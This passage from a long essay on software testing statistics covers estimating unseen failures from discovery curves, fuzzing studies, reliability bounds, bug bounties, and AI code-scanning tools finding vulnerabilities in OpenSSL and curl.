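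Even within that horizon, the guarantee is weak for rare failures because it limits the error as a fraction of the number of further observations. That suits butterflies, where every observation belongs to some species, but most of the converter's tests show no failure. An error of 0.5% of 10,000 further tests would be 50 kinds of failure, more than the team has found in its whole run.

### How widely real failures vary in frequency

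Test results do not determine the number of unknown failures, so it matters whether real programs resemble the reassuring models or the others. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) examined how discoveries grow with effort in almost 300 open-source programs. The study used more than four CPU-years of runs with two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, and measured effort as the number of machines needed to make a discovery within a fixed time.

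The study simulated thousands of machines by dividing the time of each discovery in its recorded runs by the desired number of machines, as if one fuzzer had generated inputs that many times faster. Real machines would lose some time to coordination, so the method gives a lower limit on the number of machines needed.

Each doubling of the number of machines added about as many discoveries as the previous doubling, or fewer. A straight line relating the number of vulnerabilities found to the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for more than 97% of the variation. Each additional vulnerability therefore required multiplying the number of machines again. But adding machines greatly sped up finding known vulnerabilities. In one benchmark, 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to find what a single machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. A team that can quickly reproduce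 every failure it knows about may still be far from finding a new one.

The vulnerability result is limited to discoveries across a collection of programs, rather than successive discoveries in one program, because each of the 25 programs in that benchmark contained one known vulnerability and LibFuzzer stops at the first crash. The code coverage measurements do follow single programs, and most of them show the same pattern.

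Böhme and Falk found exceptions in both directions. In three of the six programs they tested with AFL, each doubling added fewer new seeds, the inputs that AFL keeps because they exercise the program in a new way, than the last. For Wireshark, a network analyser, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage rose unexpectedly. They extended those runs to three months and found two straight stretches in the coverage curve, so an engineer who extrapolated from the first would have missed the change.

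One explanation for the overall pattern comes from a simulation of up to 1,000 kinds of failure. Each kind's chance of being discovered in a single-machine run was drawn at random from between certainty and about 1 in 4 billion, and was as likely to fall between 1/2 and 1/4 as between 1/4 and 1/8, and so on down the range. Each doubling of effort then makes roughly the same number of new kinds likely to be found. The pattern disappears if all kinds are equally likely to be discovered or if only one remains.

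Böhme and Falk infer that real vulnerabilities and program behaviours have a similarly wide spread of probabilities, because the real curves resemble the simulated ones. This is reasonable over the range of effort they covered, but it does not extend to the total, because their simulated program contains a finite number of kinds and its curve must eventually level off as well.

Faults found in actual use also seem to vary widely in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams of IBM published an analysis in 1984 of the faults in nine of the company's software products. About a third of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of running on a single machine. Most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from fixing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which customers found early. For faults found after a product had accumulated some hundreds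 of months of use, Adams thought the typical customer would do better to install a repair only after the problem occurred.

A manufacturer can still learn of a fault that causes each machine to fail only once in 5,000 years, because 10,000 machines running continuously will have about two such failures a year. Adams's data included only faults that someone had noticed, so they probably understate the share of even rarer ones.

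Adams's findings also suggest that the failure rate falls roughly as *k*/*t*, as it does late in the logarithmic model, rather than exponentially, as in Goel and Okumoto's model. The evidence is old and comes from mainframes, but few later studies have the data to check it. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most fault data lack any measure of use. IBM had one because it charged customers by machine usage.

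### Limiting the failure rate without knowing the rarities

A developer may not need most of this information for the encounter claim. A limit on the rate of new failures may be enough, even if the individual probabilities stay unknown. Bishop and Bloomfield derive such a limit in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, for a program whose developers remove each fault (a defect in the code) as soon as it causes a failure.

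Consider a fault that causes failures at an average rate λ. It survives a testing time *t* with probability *e*^(−λ*t*), and if it survives, it adds λ to the program's failure rate. Its expected contribution after testing is therefore λ*e*^(−λ*t*). A very frequent fault contributes little, because testing has almost certainly removed it, and a very rare one contributes little because it seldom causes a failure. The worst case lies in between. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(*et*), with *e* about 2.718. For *N* faults, the expected failure rate is at most

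*N*/(*et*)

*N* is the number of faults at the start of testing, before the developers removed any. Subtracting the faults found so far from *N* in the formula would be a mistake, because the factor *e*^(−λ*t*) already accounts for the possibility that testing has removed a fault. A fault known to be still present contributes its full rate λ.

If we count tests instead of time and the converter started with 48 kinds of failure, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.18% per test on its rate of new failures, a little over twice the Good–Turing estimate. If it started with 8,040 kinds, the limit rises to 30%. That limit is correct but too loose to be useful, because the actual missing mass in that population is still about 0.08%.

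The limit is reached only if every fault has the worst possible rate, 1/*t*. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the program's actual failure rate can be about 4.2 times lower than the limit. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtain a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the failure rates follow a bell curve. They argue that the structure of programs produces a distribution close to this.

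The original derivation assumes that the operational profile stays the same during testing and use, that developers notice and correctly repair each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others. If each fault causes *d* failures before developers repair it, the limit rises by a factor of *d*. A faulty repair or a new pattern of use can push the failure rate above the limit for a while, but Bishop and Bloomfield expect such effects to average out over long periods.

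The assumption about removal can fail when one fault hides others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a fault to a closed door, since nobody can reach the faults behind it until someone repairs the first one. They argue that the hidden faults add no risk beyond that of the first fault, because only users who reach the first fault could meet them. This is right if the first fault is still unrepaired at release. But if a known crash affects 3% of users and the team repairs it just before release, those users enter untested code. Up to 3% of users could then meet new failures, even though the estimate from singletons was 0.08%.

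Bishop and Bloomfield compared their predicted minimum time between failures with several sets of data. In an experiment with three versions of a program, which together contained 31 faults, most of the observed times met or exceeded the minimum, and the one clear exception came from a faulty repair. For a telephone switch, the average time was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, though it fell when customers installed the switch at new sites.

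These comparisons test the formula more than anyone's ability to use it, because *N* was based on figures that a developer does not have at the start of testing. In the experiment, *N* was the known number of faults. For the telephone switch and two other data sets, Bishop and Bloomfield set *N* at about one and a half times the number of faults already found.

*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002) acknowledges that it is hard to be sure that an estimate of *N* is close to the true number. If testing reveals more than *N* faults, the limit becomes invalid, and the paper says there is no known standard way to revise it. The limit also applies only to the average over many programs. If a program starts with one fault at the worst rate, there is a 37% chance that the fault survives testing, and the failure rate is then 1/*t*, about 2.7 times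 the limit.

The developer therefore needs an estimate of *N* that is unlikely to be too low. Chao's formula estimates a minimum, so it cannot provide one. The estimate has to come from outside the discovery curve, for instance from the number of faults usually found per thousand lines of similar code.

*N* is smaller if it counts only the faults that can cause dangerous failures. Bishop and Bloomfield report that in some safety-related systems these were 3 to 10% of all faults, so a program with ten faults might be expected to contain between 0.3 and one dangerous fault. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance that the program ever fails dangerously is at most 10%, however long it runs. But that figure comes almost entirely from the prior estimate, and Bishop and Bloomfield find it difficult to argue convincingly for such estimates. They suggest that developers test as if one fault were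 present even when they strongly believe there is none. Under the formula, showing a failure rate below one per billion hours would then take about 370 million hours of testing.

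## Changes in testing that flatten the curve

Every estimate so far assumes that testing stays the same while the curve flattens. In practice, testers leave, whoever files the reports groups some of them together, developers repair the program, and testing tools change which inputs they try. Any of these changes can lower the discovery rate, or distort an estimate made from it, while the tests could still find many more failures.

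### Fewer people looking

Suppose the converter team runs 1,000 tests a week and finds five new kinds of failure a week. Most of the testers then move to another product, and the rest run 200 tests a week and find about one new kind. On a chart plotted by week, the discovery rate drops by four fifths, although each test is as likely as before to reveal a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimator avoids this error because it divides by the number of tests, but it can be used only if someone has counted them.

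In a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders for the security flaws they report, nobody records how much searching was done, because researchers don't report the searches that find nothing. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 bounty schemes on HackerOne, a website that hosts them. Most schemes received a burst of reports within weeks of opening. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly as *t*^(−0.4), where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, a scheme that had been open for a year received about a fifth as many reports a week as in its first week.

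Some of the decline came from researchers moving to newer schemes. In the simplest model that Maillart and colleagues fitted, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing scheme. Researchers have good reason to move, because in the fitted curves the chance of finding a tenth bug within one scheme is about 1.4% of the chance of finding a first, compared with about 9% across all schemes together. Falling rewards do not explain the decline, since later bugs earned more on average.

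Migration probably explains less of the plateau in an old scheme than in a new one. Older schemes lost fewer reports to each newcomer, contrary to the study's hypothesis. In a model that allows for lasting differences between schemes, each launch reduced reports by about 1.2 a month at a scheme that had just opened and by about 0.3 at a one-year-old scheme, though the estimate of this difference is imprecise. Reports also fell as a scheme aged, even after the model had allowed for new launches. The remaining bugs may have been harder to find, or researchers may have spent less time looking for them for reasons unrelated to new launches. The study cannot separate these explanations because it has no data on hours spent.

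Schemes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many bugs reported, which suggests that individual researchers run out of ideas well before all the bugs are found. This is weak evidence that recruiting more people would increase discoveries in an old scheme, because researchers may be drawn to the schemes with the most bugs. Some exceptions to the usual decline in reports look like the result of changes in effort. Reports to the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after its scheme opened, and the study suggests publicity or changes to the scheme as possible reasons. The low number of reports before the peak did not mean that few bugs remained.

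Even with the average decline in the discovery rate, the total number of bugs found does not level off. A rate that falls as *t*^(−0.4) gives a total that grows as *t*^0.6, so each doubling of a scheme's age raises the total by about half.

### Reports merged into broad kinds

The rule for counting failures can flatten a curve by itself. Suppose the converter team tests a new feature and 40 of 4,000 tests fail, at a steady rate of one in every hundred. Each failure has a different cause in the code and needs its own repair. But the person who files the reports sorts them by what the user sees: a crash, missing text, wrong characters, a broken layout or wrong numbers. If each cause is equally likely to produce any of these five symptoms, the two counts grow as follows:

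| Tests | Causes found | Expected number of symptoms seen |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 5.0 |

After 2,000 tests, the curve for symptoms is almost flat, while the curve for causes is still a straight line. Each of the 40 causes has appeared only once, which gives a Good–Turing estimate of 1% for the chance that the next test shows a new cause. Every symptom has almost certainly appeared more than once, so the estimated chance of a new symptom is zero.

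Both estimates are correct, but the team needs the first one, because repairing one crash doesn't repair the others. Merging crashes under one heading is harmless if a single repair removes them all. Counting by repair, as Li and colleagues suggest, would keep the 40 causes separate.

A team can drift into the same error without a fixed list of symptoms. A new failure usually looks new when the list of known failures is short, but once the list has 300 entries, a busy tester can nearly always find one that looks similar enough. Mistaken matches therefore become more likely as testing goes on, which lowers the discovery rate.

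Discarding true repeats distorts the estimate in the other direction. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that people file most defects in public archives only once, however many users encounter them, so the archives lack the repeat counts the estimator needs. If every defect is a singleton, meaning it appears exactly once, the estimated chance that the next report reveals a new defect is 100%, no matter how many defects remain.

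### Failures behind other failures

Suppose 1,000 people try a new product and a crash at sign-in stops 300 of them. The other 700 use the product normally and soon stop finding new failures. The team has 1,000 reports, but only the reports from these 700 people cover anything beyond the sign-in page. If the crash affects people with accented letters in their names, they may well meet further failures in the address book and invoices once the team fixes sign-in.

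Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's argument that hidden failures add no further risk applies only to the program in its current state. They call their estimate a snapshot and do not say how the estimate for one build relates to the estimate for the next.

If the repair changes nothing else, the old reports still limit the chance of an unseen failure after it. A use of the repaired product can show an unseen failure only if it would have shown one before, or if the repaired failure would have stopped it. So the chance is at most the old missing mass plus the share of uses that the repaired failure used to stop. If the old missing mass was 0.2% and 30% could not sign in, the limit is 30.2%. That limit would hold even if all of that 30% now met an unseen failure, so it gives no information about them.

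Only tests of the repaired build can show how often people who previously could not sign in will meet new failures. If 300 of them try it and none meets a new failure, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 1%. Since the crash affected 30% of users, that corresponds to about 0.3% of all users. A fairly small trial can therefore give a useful result, provided the 300 are typical of the people whom the crash affected. But a team that saves its repairs for the end of testing never runs that trial. It sees a flat curve until the release and then ships a program in which 30% of users reach code that they have never tried.

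Repairs can also add faults. If one repair in 20 introduces a new fault, repairing the converter's 40 kinds of failure would add two faults on average. The team's 10,000 tests could not have detected them, because those tests ran the old code.

Combining tests from different builds can make the estimate too low. Suppose 1,000 tests of the repaired converter reveal two new kinds of failure, once each. These tests alone give an estimate of 0.2%, but combining them with the earlier run gives ten singletons in 11,000 tests, or 0.09%. In other cases the combined estimate is too high, because a repaired singleton cannot occur again and so remains a singleton however long testing continues. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar objection to archives that span many releases, because such archives mix samples from many different programs.

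### Fuzzers that steer by their results

A *blackbox* fuzzer generates inputs in the same way throughout a run. A *greybox* fuzzer such as AFL makes new inputs by randomly altering seeds from a collection, and it adds any input that reaches new code to the collection. Inputs made from this new seed are more likely to reach nearby code, so each new seed changes the test distribution. *Adaptive bias* is the error in an estimate that arises when earlier results change the choice of later tests.

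The error can be large. In an invented example, a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs. For the last 10,000, it has been making half its inputs by altering a new seed. One in 100 of the inputs made from that seed reaches a new piece of code, so the next input has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The last 10,000 inputs have found about 50 new pieces of code, each seen once. If no other piece of code has been seen exactly once, the Good–Turing estimator divides 50 by 10 million and gives 0.0005%, which is 1,000 times too low. The estimate is too low because nearly all of the 10 million inputs were run when the fuzzer could hardly reach this code.

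People testing by hand can cause the same error. Suppose the converter team confirms each new failure by running a second, similar document, and records both results. Every kind of failure then appears at least twice, so there are no singletons and the estimate is zero.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially understate the risk in a greybox run. If an engineer stops when such an estimate falls below her threshold, she might need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls below it too. They proposed two kinds of replacement estimator, which they wrote would let an engineer decide "with confidence" when to stop.

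Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested one estimator of each kind in 24-hour greybox runs on eight programs. The first, Reset, counts only the singletons found since a recent seed joined the collection, which in this test was the latest one. The second, Mean Local, keeps a separate record for each seed and estimates the chance that altering that seed will reach new code. It then averages these chances, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each seed. They also tried a version of Mean Local that allows for parts of a program that inputs reach together.

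| Estimator | Typical error | Range across the eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 2,600 times too low | 100 to 195,000 times too low |
| Mean Local | 70 times too high | 13 to 740 times too high |
| Mean Local, allowing for dependence | 33 times too high | 2 to 680 times too high |

The typical errors here are geometric means. The 2021 study had already found that Reset was sometimes too low and that Mean Local performed better, but these results give little reason to trust either. An engineer who relied on Reset would stop testing far too early. Lee and Böhme's formula for Reset divides the recent singletons by all the inputs in the run, which would by itself lower the estimate. Mean Local overestimates the chance of discovery, partly because it assigns a high default chance to seeds that the fuzzer has not yet altered. This makes it safer for a release decision, but waiting for it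 to fall may waste a lot of machine time.

Adaptive bias should be less of a problem on a plateau. Böhme found in 2018 that it has a large effect at the start of a run and shrinks as discoveries slow down, as one would expect, since a fuzzer that finds nothing new adds no seeds. Lee and Böhme's figures average over the whole 24 hours, including the early period, so the bias in an estimate made late in a quiet run may be much smaller than the table suggests. But one new seed can open a large part of the program and start the process again, and a tester cannot predict this from the flat part of the curve.

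### Attempts to correct the bias

Ecologists also search harder where they have already found something. In adaptive cluster sampling, a biologist who finds a rare plant in one plot then searches the neighbouring plots. She can correct for this afterwards with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each observation by its probability of entering the sample. In *Assurances in Software Testing*, Böhme calls for similar corrections and notes that testers have an advantage over ecologists, because they can compare predictions with results during the run. But while the biologist can work out her probabilities from the rules of her survey, usually nobody can calculate a fuzzer's chance of reaching a piece of code, which depends on seeds that it may or may not have found.

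In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) divided a greybox run into overlapping stretches, each short enough that the test distribution changed little within it. They shuffled the order of the results in each stretch so that it resembled a blackbox run with the same average behaviour, then estimated the rate of new coverage from it. Plotted against time on logarithmic scales, these estimates fell roughly along a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict future rates. Longer stretches give more data but also more bias.

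They tested the method on 30 week-long runs for each of five programs. On four of the five, its error was at least ten times smaller than that of a standard ecological method that ignores adaptive bias. It did especially well when predicting far ahead, up to three times the length of the run so far. But the method relies on the line staying straight, which is risky for a program like libxml2, whose coverage rose unexpectedly in Böhme and Falk's long runs. It predicts the rate at which the fuzzer reaches new code, so an engineer can use it to plan machine time but not to count the remaining failures.

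Estimating how much code a fuzzer could ever reach is harder. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations the ecologists' estimators tended to underestimate this total, and that almost no real program's coverage had clearly levelled off after seven days of fuzzing. An engineer who compares her coverage with an estimate that is too low will think she is closer to the end than she is. Adaptive bias is one possible reason for the low estimates, but nobody has yet separated its effect from the ordinary weakness of these estimators, which comes from code that inputs very rarely reach.

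One proposed remedy is to wait until the number of program elements (such as lines or branches) seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The idea is that the fuzzer's steering has little effect by then, and that no more elements remain unseen than have been seen once. The second claim holds on average when all elements are equally likely. In that case, when the two counts are equal, each element has been seen twice on average, and the number still unseen is about half the number seen once.

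The rule can fail badly when some elements are much rarer than others. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common elements and 10 million rare ones, and each rare element has a one-in-a-million chance of having appeared by the time singletons and doubletons are equal in number. The rare elements add about ten singletons, which delays that point only slightly, until the common elements have appeared about 2.1 times on average. There are then about 270 singletons and nearly 10 million unseen elements. Attanayake and colleagues accept that one can construct programs that break the rule, and they want to know whether real programs do.

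Their paper is a plan published before the experiments, so it contains no measured errors. They intend to run the same fuzzer with and without its steering and check whether the two estimates of the total agree when the two counts are equal. Agreement would suggest that adaptive bias has become small. Both estimates could still be wrong, so the researchers will also test the estimators on artificial programs in which they know exactly which code is reachable.

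In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan another check, which also has no results yet. Researchers usually group a fuzzer's inputs into blocks of time, such as 15 minutes, and record which elements each block reached. Block length is arbitrary, so changing it to five minutes or an hour should make little difference to the estimated total. The team plans to apply this check to 12 estimators on 32 real programs. An estimator that fails is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong, because it could miss the same rare elements at every block length.

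### Discoveries that arrive together

Some errors make testing look less complete than it is. When one input can reach many new parts of a program at once, the Good–Turing estimate, the usual one for code coverage, gives the expected number of new parts the next input will reach. That number can be much larger than the chance of reaching any new part.

Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a rarely used branch about 1,000 elements long. After 99 inputs there are four singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input enters the long branch, the number of singletons jumps to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

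Their correction, which adapts a method by Ma and Chao, counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton instead of counting the singletons. Only three of the 100 inputs contain one, so the estimate is 0.03. The correction would also lower the document converter's estimate if its failures came in groups. If one strange document had produced three of the eight singletons and five other documents had produced one each, the estimated chance of a new failure would be 6 in 10,000 instead of 8 in 10,000. A customer who encountered one new failure would then be more likely to encounter several at once.

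Lee and Böhme tested both methods on eight real programs, with the fuzzer's steering switched off to prevent adaptive bias. They compared each estimate with the share of later inputs that reached new code, using as many later inputs as the fuzzer had already run. The average error of the usual estimate was larger than the true value on seven of the eight programs, and 16 times the true value on one. The correction cut the absolute error to about one fifth in the median program and about one sixtieth for the database library SQLite, but made almost no difference for the image library libpng.

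The overestimate leads to wasted testing. In SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The corrected estimate reached that level after seven minutes, and the usual estimate after almost six hours. An engineer who waited for the usual estimate to fall that far would have lost hours but would not have stopped too soon.

The correction helps least on a plateau. In one run on libpng, the fuzzer had found nine singletons after six hours, each from a different input, so the two estimates were the same. Only one of the later inputs in the comparison reached new code, so both estimates were nine times too high. When few singletons remain, there may be no groups left to correct for, and most of the error comes from chance.

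"Discovery" in these experiments means reaching new code, and most new code is harmless. Lee and Böhme also examined four programs in which the fuzzer found crashes within a day. On average, the usual estimate was about 120 to 3,600 times the chance of finding a new bug, depending on the program, and the corrected estimate was about 40 to 350 times that chance. Both are therefore cautious upper limits on the chance that the next random input exposes a bug, but they are too high to estimate it accurately.

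Dependence between failures can also make a curve look flat when many failures remain. Suppose the converter has 1,000 undiscovered kinds of failure, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per test. If they occur independently, 10,000 tests will reveal about 95 of them. If they all occur only in one rare type of document, and every such document triggers them all, the average over many runs of 10,000 tests is still about 95. But about 90% of those runs will not include that type of document and will reveal none of the failures. The team could then correctly predict that its next test will probably reveal nothing new, yet underestimate the number of remaining kinds of failure by 1,000.

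## Failures that one test method cannot reach

The rare document that triggers 1,000 failures would turn up eventually if the team kept testing, but some failures never would. Suppose the converter mixes up two customers' files when both convert a document at the same moment. The team tests documents one at a time, so no test can trigger this failure, and it never affects the discovery curve or the number of singletons. The estimate of 0.08% may still be right for the team's way of testing, even while customers who all convert their files at nine in the morning encounter the failure every day.

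A failure can also occur during a test without anyone noticing. If the team checks only that the converter finishes and that the new file opens, a converter that swaps two columns of figures passes every time. A failure that occurs once in a billion tests is very unlikely to appear in a run of 10,000.

### What two equal passes can count

Fisheries biologists estimate the number of fish in a closed stretch of stream by netting it twice with equal effort and keeping the first catch out of the water. The drop from the first catch to the second shows what fraction of the fish present the net takes each time. Testers can use this *removal method* too. For example, one pass might find 100 failures and a second, equal pass might find 20 new ones.

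If there are *N* failures and a pass catches each remaining one with probability *p*, the first pass should catch *Np*. It leaves *N*(1 − *p*), of which the second should catch *Np*(1 − *p*). The second catch is a fifth of the first, so 1 − *p* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.8. *N* is then 100/0.8, or 125. Written with the two catches *c*₁ and *c*₂, the estimate is

*c*₁² / (*c*₁ − *c*₂) = 100² / (100 − 20) = 125

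The testers have found 120, so five should remain.

This assumes that all failures are equally easy to catch. If they are not, the expected value of *c*₁ is Σ *pᵢ* and that of *c*₁ − *c*₂ is Σ *pᵢ*², so the formula in effect estimates (Σ *pᵢ*)²/Σ *pᵢ*². This is never more than the true number of failures, by the same inequality that makes Chao's formula a minimum. For example, 97 failures that a pass catches 90% of the time and 125 that it catches 10% of the time would also produce catches of about 100 and 20, but about 102 failures would remain. A third pass would help to tell the two cases apart, since it should find about four new failures if all are equally easy to catch and about 11 in this example.

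A failure that the method has zero probability of finding adds nothing to either sum, and no number of further passes would reveal it. If a different method finds 300 more failures, the estimate of 125 may still have been correct for the failures that the first method could catch. Similarly, a biologist using a wide-mesh net can count the large trout accurately but catch no minnows.

Microsoft's analyst, who derived the fuzzing curve, thinks that the probabilities depend more on the fuzzer than on the product. Microsoft describes a familiar experience in which a team runs a sophisticated fuzzer for millions of iterations until it seems to have found everything, and the next day someone finds many good new bugs with five lines of Python. The analyst concludes that 12 different fuzzers running for a month should find more bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. He also warns that his equation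 cannot predict how many bugs all possible fuzzers together could find.

This is a practitioner's observation, without counts, and it does not show that the old fuzzer could never have found those bugs. It may have had a very small chance of finding some of them. A team that had already stopped testing would have missed them either way.

### AI searches of long-tested code

Since 2025, AI systems that read source code have provided a much larger test of the same idea by searching programs that people had already fuzzed and audited for years.

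One of these programs is OpenSSL, a library that secures a large share of the world's internet traffic. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, began searching it in August 2025 (AISLE, 2026). The company's own account, *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort, 2026), credits its system with finding three of the four vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in September 2025, all 12 in January 2026 and five of the seven in April 2026. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* supports the January figure, naming AISLE researchers as finders of all 12, with an outside researcher sharing the credit for one.

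*AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim to have found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received a 2025 number in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. By that count, everyone else found one. This is consistent with a plateau for the older methods, although the figure does not show how hard the others were looking.

Fort dates three of the 12 January flaws to between 1998 and 2000, but OpenSSL's list shows that the oldest flaws were minor. Only three of the 12 affect version 1.0.2, the oldest version listed, and OpenSSL rates all three Low. The one flaw rated High and the one rated Moderate affect only version 3 releases, so decades of testing had not missed them. The September 2025 group is better evidence of a serious old flaw because, according to Fort, it included a 15-year-old memory error that OpenSSL rated Moderate.

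When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had found even older flaws. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), one was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. Anthropic says the maintainers have since repaired both.

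The FFmpeg case shows that tests can run a line of code many times without exposing its fault. The line can fail only for certain data, which the tools may never have produced, or it can fail in a way that they do not detect. Code coverage records only whether a line has been reached, so the five million runs after the first added nothing to it, and an engineer who judged the testing by coverage would have considered the line fully tested.

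Anthropic also says that the model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, but the count is Anthropic's own. Finders publicise their successes, so announcements like these cannot show how often a new method finds little in an old program. The record of curl is more useful because its maintainers also publish disappointing results.

### What happened at curl

curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet, installed in phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg has led its development for almost 30 years. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes years of fuzzing, static analysis (automatic checks of the code that do not run it) and strict compiler settings. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI led to a further 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including a dozen or more for vulnerabilities.

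The first Mythos report on curl, in May 2026, listed only five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, with a severity of Low. The report listed no memory errors and no problems in the most heavily tested parts of the code. Stenberg thought this was natural because the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. He also expected more discoveries.

In late June, curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026) called a record for a single release. AISLE (2026) claims six of them and credits one to researchers who used Anthropic models and one to researchers who used OpenAI models. The rise is partly due to more effort. According to AISLE, Stenberg's post about the single Mythos finding prompted a wave of research. By late May, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate.

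The project had refused vulnerability reports for a month and feared it would get a very large number when it reopened in August. In the first week it received only seven and confirmed one of them, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. The next week it confirmed none, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] August 14, 2026*.

On 24 August, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes the post and reports that AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Within days, the maintainers had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities, all rated Low. The September release fixed ten vulnerabilities in all, a figure that Stenberg (2026) confirms in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*. The project had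 22 pending for the October release. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called one of them "rather significant", and the project brought the release forward because of it.

Anyone who applied the convergence heuristic in mid-August would have been proved wrong about the number of remaining flaws within two weeks. The comparison is unusually clean for a real program, because the empty results were public before AISLE reported anything and the maintainers decided which reports to accept. But it is only one episode, and the account comes from AISLE, which might not have written about a search that found nothing.

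The episode also shows how narrowly testers have to define a test method. All three systems use AI to analyse source code, so a tester might have treated them as one method and taken the two empty lists as evidence about what the third would find. The systems may differ in their instructions, in how they check suspected flaws, or only in computing time, so a system that missed the six flaws might still have been able to find them.

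New findings also followed an empty list from one company's tool. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source programs, sent curl a list of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all rated Low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three of the remaining four were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the fourth would have introduced the very flaw that the scanner had reported. Some of the five may have been introduced after August, since the project makes about 11 changes a day. Anthropic may also have used a different model.

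Only a small share of claims survived review in most of these searches. *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one entry in the table, a week-long review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, who presumably used OpenAI's models.

| Search of curl in 2026 | Issues reported as possible vulnerabilities or bugs | Vulnerabilities the maintainers soon confirmed |
|---|---|---|
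| Mythos, May | 5, plus about 20 ordinary bugs | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June | 22 | 1 |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45, plus 23 ordinary bugs | 5 |

These figures give reason to discount totals that only the finder has checked, including Anthropic's thousands. They also depend on the maintainers' standard, which changed during the year. By November, Stenberg's team was classing some unlikely problems as ordinary bugs when it would earlier have called them Low, so the last row would probably be higher under the old standard.

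Even so, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. Stenberg's earlier figures imply that it had published about 170 in all previous years combined.

### Why earlier testing missed so many

Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, would have avoided only 14 of the 81. A typical fuzzer raises an alarm when a program crashes or misuses memory, so most of the other 67, which came from different kinds of mistake, would probably have gone unnoticed even if a fuzzer had produced an input that triggered them. For example, two of AISLE's August findings concern a certificate check that curl could skip and a security setting on cookies that a stray tab character could defeat. In both cases curl would have kept running normally.

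One of the January flaws in OpenSSL is similar. When someone used a command-line tool to sign a file larger than 16 megabytes with certain algorithms, the tool signed only the first 16 megabytes and reported success. A fuzzer would trigger this failure only if it generated files that large, and even then it would record a normal result, because detecting the failure requires knowing what the tool was supposed to do.

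AI systems can sometimes supply that knowledge. Stenberg writes that they detect when code does not match the comment beside it or conflicts with an internet protocol's specification. They can also examine code for platforms and configurations on which the project cannot run its other analysers. The old test distribution had zero probability of revealing a flaw in such a configuration.

Stenberg adds that the AI tools have found more vulnerabilities of familiar types but no new types. A discovery curve that counted types of mistake would therefore have stayed flat throughout curl's record year, although each of the 81 flaws had to be fixed separately.

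The heuristic has predicted the severity of the remaining failures better than their number. In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been rated Low or Medium, and that the project had last published one rated High in October 2023. Mythos's failure to find memory errors in the core code also suggests that fuzzing and audits had worked well on the failures they could detect. A user who had expected only minor flaws to remain in curl would mostly have been right, at least until the report that brought the October release forward, but the same expectation would have been wrong for OpenBSD.

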